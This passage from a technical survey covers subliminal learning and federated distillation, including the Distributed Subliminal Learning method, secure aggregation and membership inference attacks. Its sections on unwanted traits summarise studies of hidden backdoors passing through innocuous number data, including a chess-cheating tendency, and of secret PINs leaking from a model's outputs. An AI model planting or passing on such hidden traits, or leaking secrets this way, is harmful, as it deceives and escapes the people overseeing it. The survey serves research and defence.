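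Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a more specific mechanism. They found that an instruction to love cats acts on a model much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal signals. Training on the numbers the teacher writes teaches the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Hadley and Gultepe, however, trained a steering vector on a teacher's output and found that a preference transferred when the teacher had been steered with a vector, but not when it had been given an instruction.

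A larger challenge to the simple story comes from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found that in language models, preferences can pass between models that started from different weights, although usually more weakly. They trained many students on number sequences and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every comparison student. For the Pythia family of small models, the results were:

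| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 1 point |

In another family, OLMo, sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing only the training data. Tang and colleagues also gave students sequences that were random except for how often each number appeared, which matched the teacher's usage. These sequences produced 40–92% of the usual transfer in Pythia but 5–36% in OLMo. Some of the signal is therefore simple enough for a different model to pick up.

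This doesn't contradict the theorem, which says that a shared start is sufficient, not that it is necessary. But it limits how far the digit experiment generalises. Two small networks with different random weights have nothing in common before training, whereas two language models trained on similar text probably share many associations. The accounts agree that the data's apparent subject is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. They differ on how much this learning depends on an exact match between teacher and student. At present, the case that an exact match is necessary is much stronger for small networks than for language models.

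### Irrelevant inputs don't make outputs harmless

A client that shares its outputs on random inputs still reveals part of what it learned from its private data. The ghost-output student reached 55% accuracy by learning from outputs that were never trained. Federated clients normally send their class logits, which private training shapes directly, so a server should be able to learn more from them. Fenoglio and colleagues built Distributed Subliminal Learning on this effect, with clients that all start from a common model. They claim no privacy guarantee.

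In such a system the server also knows the starting weights, since it needs them to train its own student, and this should help it copy a single client's model. The digit experiment shows that an ability can leak this way, but not that a server can recover a particular training image.

Giving clients different starting weights would make this harder, but a federated system that relies on random inputs would also lose much of its useful learning. Chauhan and Shah averaged the ghost outputs of teachers with different starting weights. The student scored 64% with one teacher, 35% with two and 20% with five. They estimate that the averaged outputs on real digits still contained as much information about which digit was which, but the student could no longer use it. They suggest using several such teachers as a defence against hidden traits.

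### Unwanted traits

A client's model can pass on anything else it has learned in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The rate was 20.2% for women's names the teacher hadn't trained on.

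In another test, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the pieces' positions. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of teachers that hadn't been steered to cheat. *Beyond Owls* also found that the amount of detail in the teacher's outputs can matter. A teacher learned to predict an arbitrary mathematical function, and a student that matched its probabilities for the next word picked up some of this skill from unrelated text. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned the format of the answers, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average.

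*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven more tasks. The main risk it addresses is a trait that nobody has thought to test for, since neither filtering the data nor checking the student's known behaviours would reveal it. The same problem can arise in federated learning, because a client's records may contain mislabelled cases or a planted backdoor that the client doesn't know about.

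Such a trait doesn't always reach the student. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then gave the teacher a fault that made it confuse trousers with sandals. Students matched only its digit outputs on real digits. A very narrow network passed on about 41% of the fault, wider ones passed on less, and small convolutional networks passed on almost none. Zhang and Chen attribute this to the fault barely changing the digit outputs, which left students little to copy. Ghost outputs on noise, however, passed on nearly all of the digit-reading ability of every fully connected network except the narrowest. They didn't try ghost outputs with convolutional networks. Random inputs may therefore pass on faults more readily than ordinary task data, although neither experiment tested a faulty client in a federated system.

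The fault would also be harder for a server to notice. If a FedMD client labels public photos of trousers as sandals, the server can compare its answers with the other clients' answers or with the true labels. Random pixels have no true label, and clients' answers to them differ for many reasons besides a fault. Federated averaging has a similar problem, since a server can't find a backdoor just by looking at the weights.

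The best way to block a trait in the digit experiment requires knowing the trait in advance, because Kitkana and Arora needed labelled digits to work out which part of each update to remove. They also tried liminal training, which needs no such knowledge because it only keeps the student's outputs close to its initial ones early in training. This method had reduced subliminal learning in small language models, but in the digit experiment it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

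## Distributed Subliminal Learning: random inputs within the range of the data

In the ghost-output experiment, one student learned from one teacher's outputs on noise. Fenoglio and colleagues extended the idea to many clients that train a model together. Their method, Distributed Subliminal Learning (DSL), has two versions. In one, clients train an image classifier over many rounds and send their logits on random inputs. In the other, clients fine-tune a language model and send number sequences once. Neither version needs public data or a generator, and clients never send weights. The random inputs for the classifiers still depend on the private data in one way, because DSL keeps them within the range of the real data's values.

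### How a round works

Every round of the classification version starts from one global model:

1. The server sends the global model to every client.
2. Each client trains it for five passes over its private records.
3. Each client generates random inputs, runs its newly trained model on them and sends the logits to the server.
4. The server generates the same inputs and trains the global model for up to five passes to reproduce the clients' logits. The result is the next global model.

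With $K$ clients and $M$ inputs per client, the server minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_k(x_{k,i})) \,\|\, \sigma(z_\theta(x_{k,i}))\big).$$

Here $x_{k,i}$ is client $k$'s $i$-th input, $z_k$ gives that client's logits, $z_\theta$ gives the logits of the model the server is training, $\sigma$ is the softmax and $p_k$ is the client's weight in the total. This is the usual distillation loss at temperature 1, without the true-label term.

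On MNIST and CIFAR-10, clients also send three ghost outputs, which the server matches along with the ten class logits. On MNIST, more ghost outputs generally gave better accuracy, but they also increase traffic, since three of them make every answer 30% longer.

The clients and the server generate the same inputs from a shared seed, so clients upload only their model outputs. On CIFAR-10, each client uploads 13 numbers for each of 4,096 inputs per round, or about 213 kB at four bytes per number.

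DSL reduces only upload traffic. Clients still download the whole global model in every round, as in federated averaging. They must also all use the same network architecture, which FedMD does not require.

Fenoglio and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the inputs. With private inputs, each client draws its own set, and the server trains on all the sets together. "Private" means only that the clients use different inputs, because the server can regenerate every set. With shared inputs, all clients compute logits for the same set, and the server trains on the average logits for each input. For the same upload, private inputs give the server more distinct inputs to train on. If 20 clients each use 2,048 inputs, the server trains on about 41,000 different inputs when they are private and 2,048 when they are shared.

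### Three kinds of random input

For the simplest inputs, the generator draws each coordinate independently and uniformly from the range of values seen in the training data. An image made this way looks like television static.

Blurred inputs start as Gaussian noise. The generator smooths the noise into soft blobs, so that neighbouring pixels have similar values. It then rescales the image to the mean and standard deviation of the training data and clips values outside the observed range.

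Fourier inputs are sums of waves with random strengths, scaled by $1/f$ for a wave of frequency $f$. This makes slow waves, which vary gradually across the image, stronger than fast ones, so broad patches dominate, as in ordinary photos. The generator then rescales and cuts off the values as it does for blurred inputs.

Drawing inputs from within the data's range presumably keeps them close to the region where private training changed the network. Fenoglio and colleagues compared the three families but not wider or narrower ranges, so it is unclear how strongly accuracy depends on the range.

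### When a range gives someone away

All three families of inputs use the range of the training data, and two also use its mean and standard deviation, although Fenoglio and colleagues describe the inputs as independent of the clients' private data. For ordinary photos this hardly matters, because pixels run from 0 to 255 whatever the picture shows, so anyone can know the range without seeing a private image.

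A table of patients is different, because the minimum and maximum of a column are usually the values of particular people. If the maximum age is 103, an attacker who knows that a certain 103-year-old lives nearby can guess that this person is a patient. If the maximum is 98, the attacker knows that the person isn't a patient. A range can also reveal something about all the patients: if the column for a certain drug runs from 0 to 0, none of the clinic's patients takes that drug.

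People who release health statistics already treat ranges this way. In its guide *Applying statistical disclosure control*, OpenSAFELY tells researchers who analyse NHS health records to remove minimum and maximum values, which often relate to one or two individuals. It makes an exception for broad characteristics of a sample, such as a study of schoolchildren aged 11 to 16. It also tells them to remove averages that describe seven or fewer patients.

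Averages over larger groups can also leak an individual's data if clients update them. Suppose a ward's average stay is 4.0 days over 10 patients, and 4.5 days after one more patient joins. The total has gone from 40 to 49.5 days, so the new patient stayed for 9.5 days. A federated system that recomputed its input statistics whenever clients added records would allow this subtraction.

Whoever generates the inputs also needs to know the range. In Fenoglio and colleagues' experiments, all clients held parts of one benchmark, so the range was already available. Real clients would have to combine theirs. If the server regenerates a client's inputs from that client's own range, it has to know that range. If all clients use a common range, each of them learns the extremes of the whole group's data.

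Clients can avoid the problem by fixing the range in advance from public knowledge, for example 0 to 120 for ages. The differential privacy library diffprivlib expects its users to do this. Its classifiers take the bounds as a setting, and if the user omits them, the library computes them from the data and issues a privacy warning. For DSL, overly wide bounds would produce more inputs unlike any real record, and the effect on accuracy is unknown.

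The Tiny ImageNet experiment is an intermediate case. Its random inputs imitate the internal features that a pretrained network computes from photos. These features have no natural limits like 0 and 255, so clients can't know the range without looking at data. The extremes come from particular photos, but they reveal far less than an age does, since a single feature value rarely means anything to a person. Clients could measure the range on public photos instead.

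### What the student recovers

The shared-initialisation theorem shows that a student's first step won't go against its teacher's. Fenoglio and colleagues prove that, as long as the clients' weights stay close to the global model, the student ends up with the average of the clients' weight updates, except in directions that the random inputs don't probe.

Let $\delta_k$ be the change that local training made to client $k$'s weights, and let $\delta$ be the change that distillation makes to the global model. For small changes and many random inputs, the server's loss is approximately

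$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k\, (\delta - \delta_k)^\top H\, (\delta - \delta_k), \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top C(x)\, J(x)\big].$$

As before, $J(x)$ gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The matrix $C(x)$ accounts for the softmax, and $H$ measures how strongly a given change in the weights shows up in the outputs on random inputs. Completing the square turns the sum into

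$$\frac{1}{2}(\delta - \bar\delta)^\top H\,(\delta - \bar\delta) + \text{a term without } \delta, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_k p_k\, \delta_k.$$

The loss is smallest at $\delta = \bar\delta$, the update that federated averaging would have made. It is equally small at $\bar\delta + v$ for any $v$ with $Hv = 0$. Such a $v$ is a change in the weights that cannot be detected with random inputs.

Suppose a unit has two weights and no softmax, and local training changes the weights by (1, 2) at client A and (3, 0) at client B, so the average update is (2, 1). On the input (1, 0), the output rises by 1 at A and 3 at B, an average of 2. On (0, 1), it rises by 2 at A and 0 at B, an average of 1. A student that matches these average rises changes its weights by (2, 1), the average update. If the second coordinate of every random input were zero, the outputs would not depend on the second weight, so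 training the student on them would recover the first weight's average change of 2 but leave the second weight unchanged.

Private inputs add an error of their own. Suppose A happens to draw only (1, 0) and B only (0, 1). The student then learns to raise its output by 1 on A's input and by 0 on B's, and ends up with the update (1, 0) instead of (2, 1). With thousands of inputs per client, such accidents mostly even out. Fenoglio and colleagues bound what remains by

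$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu - \varepsilon} \sum_k p_k\, \|\delta_k - \bar\delta\|,$$

counting only the directions that the inputs probe. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which any client's sample of inputs misrepresents the full distribution (it has nothing to do with the privacy budget), and $\mu$ is how strongly the inputs probe the weakest of those directions. The error shrinks with more inputs and grows as the clients' updates differ more. Shared inputs don't cause this error, because every client's outputs come from the same sample, but a small shared set may leave more directions unprobed.

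All of this holds only near the global model. Five passes of local training may well take a client further than that, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the server's own training. Fenoglio and colleagues use the theorem to explain why the method can work and don't claim that it guarantees convergence.

### Accuracy and traffic

Fenoglio and colleagues tested DSL for up to 200 rounds with 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. They used a fully connected network for MNIST's handwritten digits and a convolutional ResNet9 for CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, they froze a ready-made vision transformer and trained only a small fully connected network on top of it. They fed the random inputs directly into this small network, bypassing the transformer.

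The table gives test accuracy, with the total upload from all clients in brackets. DSL used private inputs, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 97.3% (2.4 GiB) | 66.3% (15.0 GiB) | 68.1% (0.73 GiB) |
| DFRD | 97.2% (2.2 GiB) | 66.5% (11.9 GiB) | 68.1% (0.69 GiB) |
| FedGen | 97.3% (2.2 GiB) | 66.4% (9.3 GiB) | 61.6% (0.18 GiB) |
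| FedDF | 96.7% (1.6 GiB) | 66.1% (10.1 GiB) | 66.9% (0.49 GiB) |
| FedMD | 92.4% (0.03 GiB) | 40.3% (0.003 GiB) | 45.7% (0.15 GiB) |
| DSL | 96.8% (0.27 GiB) | 56.3% (0.11 GiB) | 63.8% (0.10 GiB) |

On MNIST, DSL came within about half a point of federated averaging's accuracy (96.83% against 97.34%) while uploading 8.9 times less data. On CIFAR-10 it uploaded 136 times less data, but its accuracy was 10 points lower. DFRD, FedGen and FedDF mostly matched federated averaging's accuracy, but their clients upload weights, so they saved at most 38% of the traffic on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

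The 8.9-fold saving on MNIST counts only uploads. One client's logits take up about 1/25 as much space as the network's weights, so the saving implies that DSL needed almost three times as many rounds as federated averaging. DSL also sends the full model to every client in each round. By this arithmetic, DSL moved about 7 GiB counting both uploads and downloads, while federated averaging moved less than 5 GiB. DSL still makes sense for devices such as phones that download much faster than they upload, but hospitals with symmetrical connections would gain nothing on a network this small.

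FedMD looks far worse here than in Gong and colleagues' comparison, where it beat federated averaging on CIFAR-10. Each client uploaded about 160 kB over the whole run, which is enough to send ten logits for each of 4,000 images once. FedMD as Li and Wang designed it sends predictions on 5,000 images in every round. Fenoglio and colleagues warn that a low upload can be a sign of failure, because a run that isn't learning stops early, and that probably happened to FedMD. DSL's 16-point lead over it may therefore be weak evidence about how random inputs compare with public ones.

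The other baselines may also be capable of better results. Federated averaging scored 66% on evenly divided CIFAR-10 photos. In Gong and colleagues' tests, it reached 79% with the same number of clients and less evenly divided data, though with a different network. SCAFFOLD, a variant that corrects for differences between clients, scored ten points below plain federated averaging and uploaded 86 GiB.

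Clients can recover accuracy by sharing outputs on more inputs. On CIFAR-10, Fenoglio and colleagues raised the number of shared inputs to 65,536 and reached 63.0% accuracy, about 3 points below federated averaging. The total upload was 2.1 GiB, 19 times as much as in the table but still a seventh of what federated averaging sent.

### Matching the inputs to the network

The best kind of random input depends mostly on the network. The next table shows accuracy at the largest number of inputs that Fenoglio and colleagues tried with each network. For Tiny ImageNet, it instead shows accuracy at the best setting.

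| Network and data | Inputs | Uniform | Blurred | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, MNIST | 32,768 shared | 96.7% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| LeNet5 (convolutional), MNIST | 8,192 shared | 52.8% | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| ResNet9 (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 65,536 shared | 18.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Dense layers on frozen features, Tiny ImageNet | 1,024 per client | 63.8% | 60.5% | not tested |

The two MNIST rows use the same digits, so the reversal must come from the network. A dense layer has a separate weight for every pixel, and independent pixel values test each weight separately. Blurring gives neighbouring pixels similar values, which hides differences between their weights. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and combines their outputs. Any two images of static contain much the same mixture of local patterns, so the network probably responds to all of them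 in nearly the same way.

The clients' answers fit this explanation. Fenoglio and colleagues measured how evenly the answers were spread over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where 100% is perfectly even. With 32,768 shared inputs, the ResNet9s scored 92% on blurred images and 53% on uniform noise, so on noise they kept giving the same few answers. A dense network on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest on uniform noise, at 99%. A very uneven spread seems to be a bad sign, though an even one doesn't guarantee that a student will learn.

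This probably also explains why Lin and colleagues' photo classifiers learned so little from noise, while Li and colleagues' dense digit classifier learned more from noise than from real digits. A photo classifier can learn from random inputs if they have some of the smoothness of photos.

How much additional inputs help depends on their kind. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of shared Fourier inputs from 4,096 to 65,536 raised accuracy from 45% to 62%, while the same increase with uniform inputs raised it from 12% to 18%. There also seems to be a minimum number of inputs. LeNet5 stayed at 13%, close to guessing, with 1,024 shared blurred inputs, but reached 92% with 4,096. With 1,024 private blurred inputs per client, it reached 95%. On Tiny ImageNet, 64 private inputs per client were enough for 60.5% accuracy, and using more than 1,024 only added traffic.

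With uniform noise, the ResNet9 reached 42% accuracy using 4,096 private inputs per client (about 82,000 in all), but only 18% using 65,536 shared inputs. The theorem doesn't explain why shared inputs would do so much worse when there are nearly as many of them. The private result varied by 15 points between runs, so it may be due in large part to chance.

A group that adopts DSL would therefore have to find out which inputs suit its network, most likely by trial and error. Each trial sends the server another set of outputs, which adds to whatever information the outputs leak.

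### Hiding each client in the average

The theorem describes an average over clients, but it also holds for a single client. If the server distils from client A's logits alone, the average update is A's own update. With private inputs, the server can do this because it has A's logits, the seed for A's inputs and the global model that A started from. It could then estimate the update that A did not share, at least in the directions the inputs probe, and try gradient inversion on the estimate. The attack would only be as good as the approximation behind the theorem, and clients could make it much harder by hiding their individual logits from the server.

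Secure aggregation can do this for shared inputs. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed it to add up long lists of numbers, one from each user, so that the server learns only the totals. The lists must have the same length, and entries in the same position must correspond. Shared inputs satisfy both conditions, because position 1 of every client's list holds its "cat" logit for the first input, position 2 holds its "dog" logit for the same input, and so on. If three clients' cat logits are 4, −1 and 3, the server learns only their sum, 6. It divides by three to get 2, the number it would have trained on anyway. If clients have different weights, each multiplies its logits by its weight before masking them.

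With private inputs, position 1 holds A's cat logit for one random image, B's for another and C's for a third. Their total is still 6, but it isn't any client's output or the average output on any image, so the server has no training target. Clients could instead send a list with places for every client's outputs and put zeros in the other clients' places. The total would then contain all the outputs, but the server could tell which client sent each one because their positions are known. With 20 clients, every message would also be 20 times as long.

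Matching the accuracy of private inputs takes more inputs when they are shared, and on a small network the extra traffic cancels the savings. On MNIST, shared inputs needed a set of 32,768 to match the 96.8% accuracy of private ones, for a total upload of 2.7 GiB, more than federated averaging needed. With 16,384 inputs, the upload was 1.4 GiB and accuracy was 95.7%. On CIFAR-10, 4,096 shared blurred inputs gave 56.3% accuracy with an upload of 0.21 GiB, twice that of private inputs but still 70 times less than federated averaging's. Masking also adds some traffic. In one of Bonawitz and colleagues' examples, with 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit numbers each, it raised the total by 73%.

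Secure aggregation also makes it harder to spot a client that sends misleading logits. *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts secure aggregation to federated distillation and tries to address this problem. Clients split their logits into encoded pieces and exchange the pieces directly with one another. Before adding up the pieces they hold, they compare how their logits are distributed and leave out those that look biased. The server can decode only the final total. Fenoglio and colleagues didn't combine DSL with any such protocol. With one, the server would still learn the average logits and, by the theorem, roughly the average update, which is about what it learns from federated averaging with secure aggregation.

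### Number sequences from language models

The language-model version of DSL runs only once. Each client starts from the same ready-made model and fine-tunes it with LoRA, which keeps the large weight matrices fixed and trains a small adapter for each. The client then prompts its fine-tuned model to continue lists of three to eight random numbers and sends the continuations to the server. The server trains a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations from all clients.

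In the first experiment, three clients taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the cat as its favourite animal, pasta as its favourite food or the maple as its favourite tree. Each sent 40,000 number lists. Fenoglio and colleagues measured how much more often the resulting model named the taught favourite than the original did, in percentage points:

| Favourite | Client's own model | Average of the adapters | DSL |
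|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 98.2 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Pasta | 96.1 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
| Maple | 98.3 | 82.4 | 93.8 |

Each client contributed something different, and a single model acquired nearly all of it. The lists were 1.6 to 2.5 MiB per client, 31 to 49 times smaller than an adapter.

The second experiment used a real skill. Ten clients fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 problems each from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems in words. Each then sent 12,000 number lists, or 0.72 MiB against 35 MiB for an adapter. The scores below are for 500 other problems:

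| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.2% |
| Average of the ten adapters | 10.8% |
| DSL | 32.2% |
| Clients' own models, on average | 58.9% |

The student learned something about maths problems from lists of numbers with no maths problems in them. It still scored 27 points below the clients' own models, so the clients would have done better to keep those. The clients also had little to teach one another because their training data overlapped. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems and each of the ten clients drew 4,000, so the average problem went to about five of them.

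The average of the adapters is a weak baseline. LoRA adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Fenoglio and colleagues averaged the clients' $A$s and $B$s separately, but the product of those averages isn't the average of the products. For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, with $B = A = 1$ for client 1 and $B = A = -1$ for client 2. Each client's adapter adds 1 to the weight, but $B$ and $A$ both average to 0, so the combined adapter adds nothing. With larger matrices, the result mixes one client's $B$ with another's $A$, although they never trained together. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) proves that this error has a minimum size and attributes to it the fragility of such averages when clients' data differ. *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that the error builds up over many rounds and slows convergence. A server could multiply each client's $B$ and $A$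 first and then average the products, with no extra upload. Fenoglio and colleagues didn't report that comparison, so DSL's 21-point lead probably overstates its advantage over sending adapters.

The original model's 10.2% is also suspiciously low. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), by the model's makers, gives 68.5% on GSM8K for the 1.5B model without instruction training, which is more than the clients' fine-tuned models scored. The two tests may have prompted the models or extracted the final answers differently. If the original model could already solve many of the problems but didn't give its answers in the expected form, fine-tuning may mainly have taught the clients' models that form. The student may then have picked up a formatting habit from the number lists, and less arithmetic than the scores suggest. That would fit the preference experiment and the earlier work on owls and cats,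 where the numbers also transmitted a tendency. Fenoglio and colleagues could test this by giving the original model worked examples in the expected format and measuring the gain from that score.

### Uneven data and missing attacks

The theorem requires all clients to start from the same model, and they did in every experiment. Fenoglio and colleagues leave open whether the method works for clients with different networks or separately trained models. They also tested only one family of language models.

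The clients' data were mostly spread evenly, with each client holding a random sample of the whole. This is an unusually easy test for the field. Of the 51 systems that Freire and colleagues reviewed, only one used evenly spread data, and three-quarters combined several kinds of unevenness. DSL would probably perform worse on uneven data than its results suggest. By the theorem, the best it can do is recover the average update, which is poor when the data are very uneven. That weakness led researchers to replace federated averaging. Private inputs would add to the problem, because the bound on their error grows as the clients' updates diverge.

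Fenoglio and colleagues say that keeping gradients on the clients removes a known leak but doesn't guarantee privacy. They didn't test attacks that infer membership, reconstruct data, infer the label mix or copy the model, so it is unknown how much the logits reveal. A client's label mix looks easiest to infer. The server knows the model the client started from, so any shift in the answers to random inputs must come from the client's own training. If one hospital's answers to noise images move towards "pneumonia" while the other hospitals' answers don't, the server can guess that this hospital trained on many pneumonia cases. Averaging over thousands of inputs would make even a small shift visible.

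Number lists written by a language model can carry more precise information than a preference. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions, told it to keep the PIN secret and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They removed every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they worked out 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The attacker needs the weights of the model that wrote the lists to test which PIN makes them most likely. A DSL server has the original model but not the client's adapter, and a client's records would affect the adapter's weights, not the model's instructions. The same attack therefore wouldn't work directly on DSL, but a client can't assume that its lists are harmless just because they look random.

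## Membership inference: finding training records through a teacher's outputs

In a membership attack, the attacker already has a record, such as a scan or a row from a patient table, and wants to know whether a client trained on it. Fenoglio and colleagues didn't test DSL against such attacks, so the evidence comes mostly from systems whose proxy inputs are real data. In those systems, attackers can use the outputs to identify some of the training records.

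### The likelihood-ratio test

Models tend to be more confident on records they trained on, so the simplest attack flags any record whose correct class gets a high probability. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. Half the candidate images were training images, called members, and the attack classified 60% of the candidates correctly. But of the 1% of images on which the classifier was most confident, only 48% were members, because a good classifier is also confident about easy images it didn't train on.

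Their own attack, LiRA (short for likelihood-ratio attack), compares the model with other models' behaviour on the same record:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the client's and trains many "shadow" models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Each shadow model gives the record's true class a probability $p$. The attacker converts this to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because these scores roughly follow a bell curve and the probabilities don't.
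3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the scores of those that didn't.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ for the record and computes how much better the first curve explains it than the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

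5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record is a member.

Suppose the scores average 4 (a probability of 98%) for models trained with the record and 1 (73%) for models trained without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the record a probability of 97%, its score is about 3.5, and the likelihood ratio is $e^3$, or about 20. For an easy picture, both averages might be near 4, so the same 97% would give a ratio near 1 and almost no evidence to the attacker.

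By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test finds more members at the same false-positive rate than one that thresholds the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces each model to a single score and assumes those scores are normally distributed.

The attack takes a lot of computation, but the same shadow models can test many records because each trains on a random half of the data. Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256. A version that needs less computation, called offline LiRA, uses only models that never saw the record and estimates how often such a model would be as confident as the target. In the example, that would be about 0.6% of the time. With the same number of shadow models, offline LiRA found at most 20% fewer members when the attacker allowed one false alarm per thousand non-members.

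### Why false alarms matter so much

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of a privacy attack. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first exposes anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). A true positive rate of 1% at a false positive rate of 1% is no better than guessing.

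The next table shows the rates LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10 and what they would mean for an attacker with a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are patients of a clinic.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Patients flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 8 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 2.2% | 2 | 0.1 |

Even at one false alarm per thousand, more than half of the records the attacker flags were not in the training data. At the stricter setting, the attacker finds only two patients but can be fairly sure of both.

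Carlini and colleagues' tests favoured the attacker in several ways. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) trained the target models with stronger protection against overfitting and, where possible, started from pretrained networks. They set the threshold using only shadow models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. Under these conditions, the share of flagged records that were members often fell from nearly 100% to much less. The set of records flagged at very low false positive rates also changed a lot when they retrained the models, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable.

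Researchers have also found that the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records closely tracks the success of a membership inference attack. A client could compute this ratio before it sends anything. The ratio would probably be high for a small client that trains for many passes on a few dozen records.

### Attacking a teacher through its answers to other questions

Distillation was once proposed as a defence against membership inference. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes one version, in which an unprotected teacher labels a separate set of records and the released model trains only on those the teacher labels with confidence. Because the released model never trains on private records, it seems unlikely to reveal them.

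Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that this protection is limited. They trained teachers on images from a pool of 30,000 CIFAR-10 photos, used them to label 14,725 other photos, and trained students on the resulting probabilities. To attack a student, they repeated the process with shadow teachers and shadow students, then ran LiRA on the students. On average, the attack was less accurate than one on the teacher, but distillation barely protected many records. For 5% of the photos, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. On the tabular datasets Purchase-100 and Texas-100, it fell by less than 5 and 4 points, respectively, for the same share of records.

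The student can only have learned about the private photos from the teacher's answers, so Jagielski and colleagues also attacked the answers directly. This attacker is in much the same position as a server in federated distillation, because it sees outputs on known inputs and never queries the teacher on the record in question. For each private record $j$ and each other input $i$, the attacker compares the outputs of shadow teachers that trained on $j$ with the outputs of those that didn't. It then multiplies the likelihood ratios for the inputs:

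$$\Lambda_j = \prod_{i \in Q_j} \frac{p^{\text{in}}_{j,i}(s_i)}{p^{\text{out}}_{j,i}(s_i)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the target teacher's logit on input $i$ for the class of record $j$, and $Q_j$ is the set of ten inputs on which the two groups of shadow teachers differ most on average. When Jagielski and colleagues instead used all the inputs and the logit for each input's own class, the attack did no better than chance.

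One of the private photos showed a red parrot and was labelled "bird". Only two of the ten most informative inputs for it were photos of birds. The other eight showed different things with similar red colours, which a teacher trained on the parrot photo scored as slightly more bird-like than a teacher that had not. From the teacher's outputs on those ten photos, the attack correctly identified whether the parrot photo was in the training set 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

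The parrot photo was unusually easy to identify as a training record. Across all CIFAR-10 photos, the attack found about 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is ten times better than chance, but it missed nearly all members. It used 4,000 shadow models, although each was small enough that all the CIFAR-10 experiments together took less than a week on one graphics processor.

Attacking the student worked better than directly attacking the teacher outputs it was trained on. The student can't contain more information about the private photos than those outputs do, so the direct attack must have missed some of that information. A server that receives a client's outputs can also train a student on them and attack that student.

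Several conditions made the leak worse:

- When Jagielski and colleagues put near-duplicates of private photos back among the teacher's inputs, the attack on the answers improved sharply for those photos.
- Adding mislabelled records to the teacher's training set made other records easier to detect, both in the teacher and in its answers.
- Higher distillation temperatures leaked slightly more from the student, an effect that a later section examines.

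Distillation also gave little protection to private records used as its inputs. Even an attacker who had to train stand-ins for the teacher found up to 1% of these records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

These attacks assume that the attacker has plenty of data similar to the private data. Later work has relaxed this assumption. *GLiRA* (2024) trains the shadow models by distilling the target itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture or have its training dataset. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studies membership inference in language models, and Shi and colleagues applied LiRA to federated distillation.

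### What a server learns from answers on public data

Shi and colleagues attacked FedMD, DS-FL and *Cronus* (2019), each with ten clients. In Cronus, clients send probabilities on unlabelled public data, and the server discards outlying answers before averaging so that a few malicious clients can't spoil the result.

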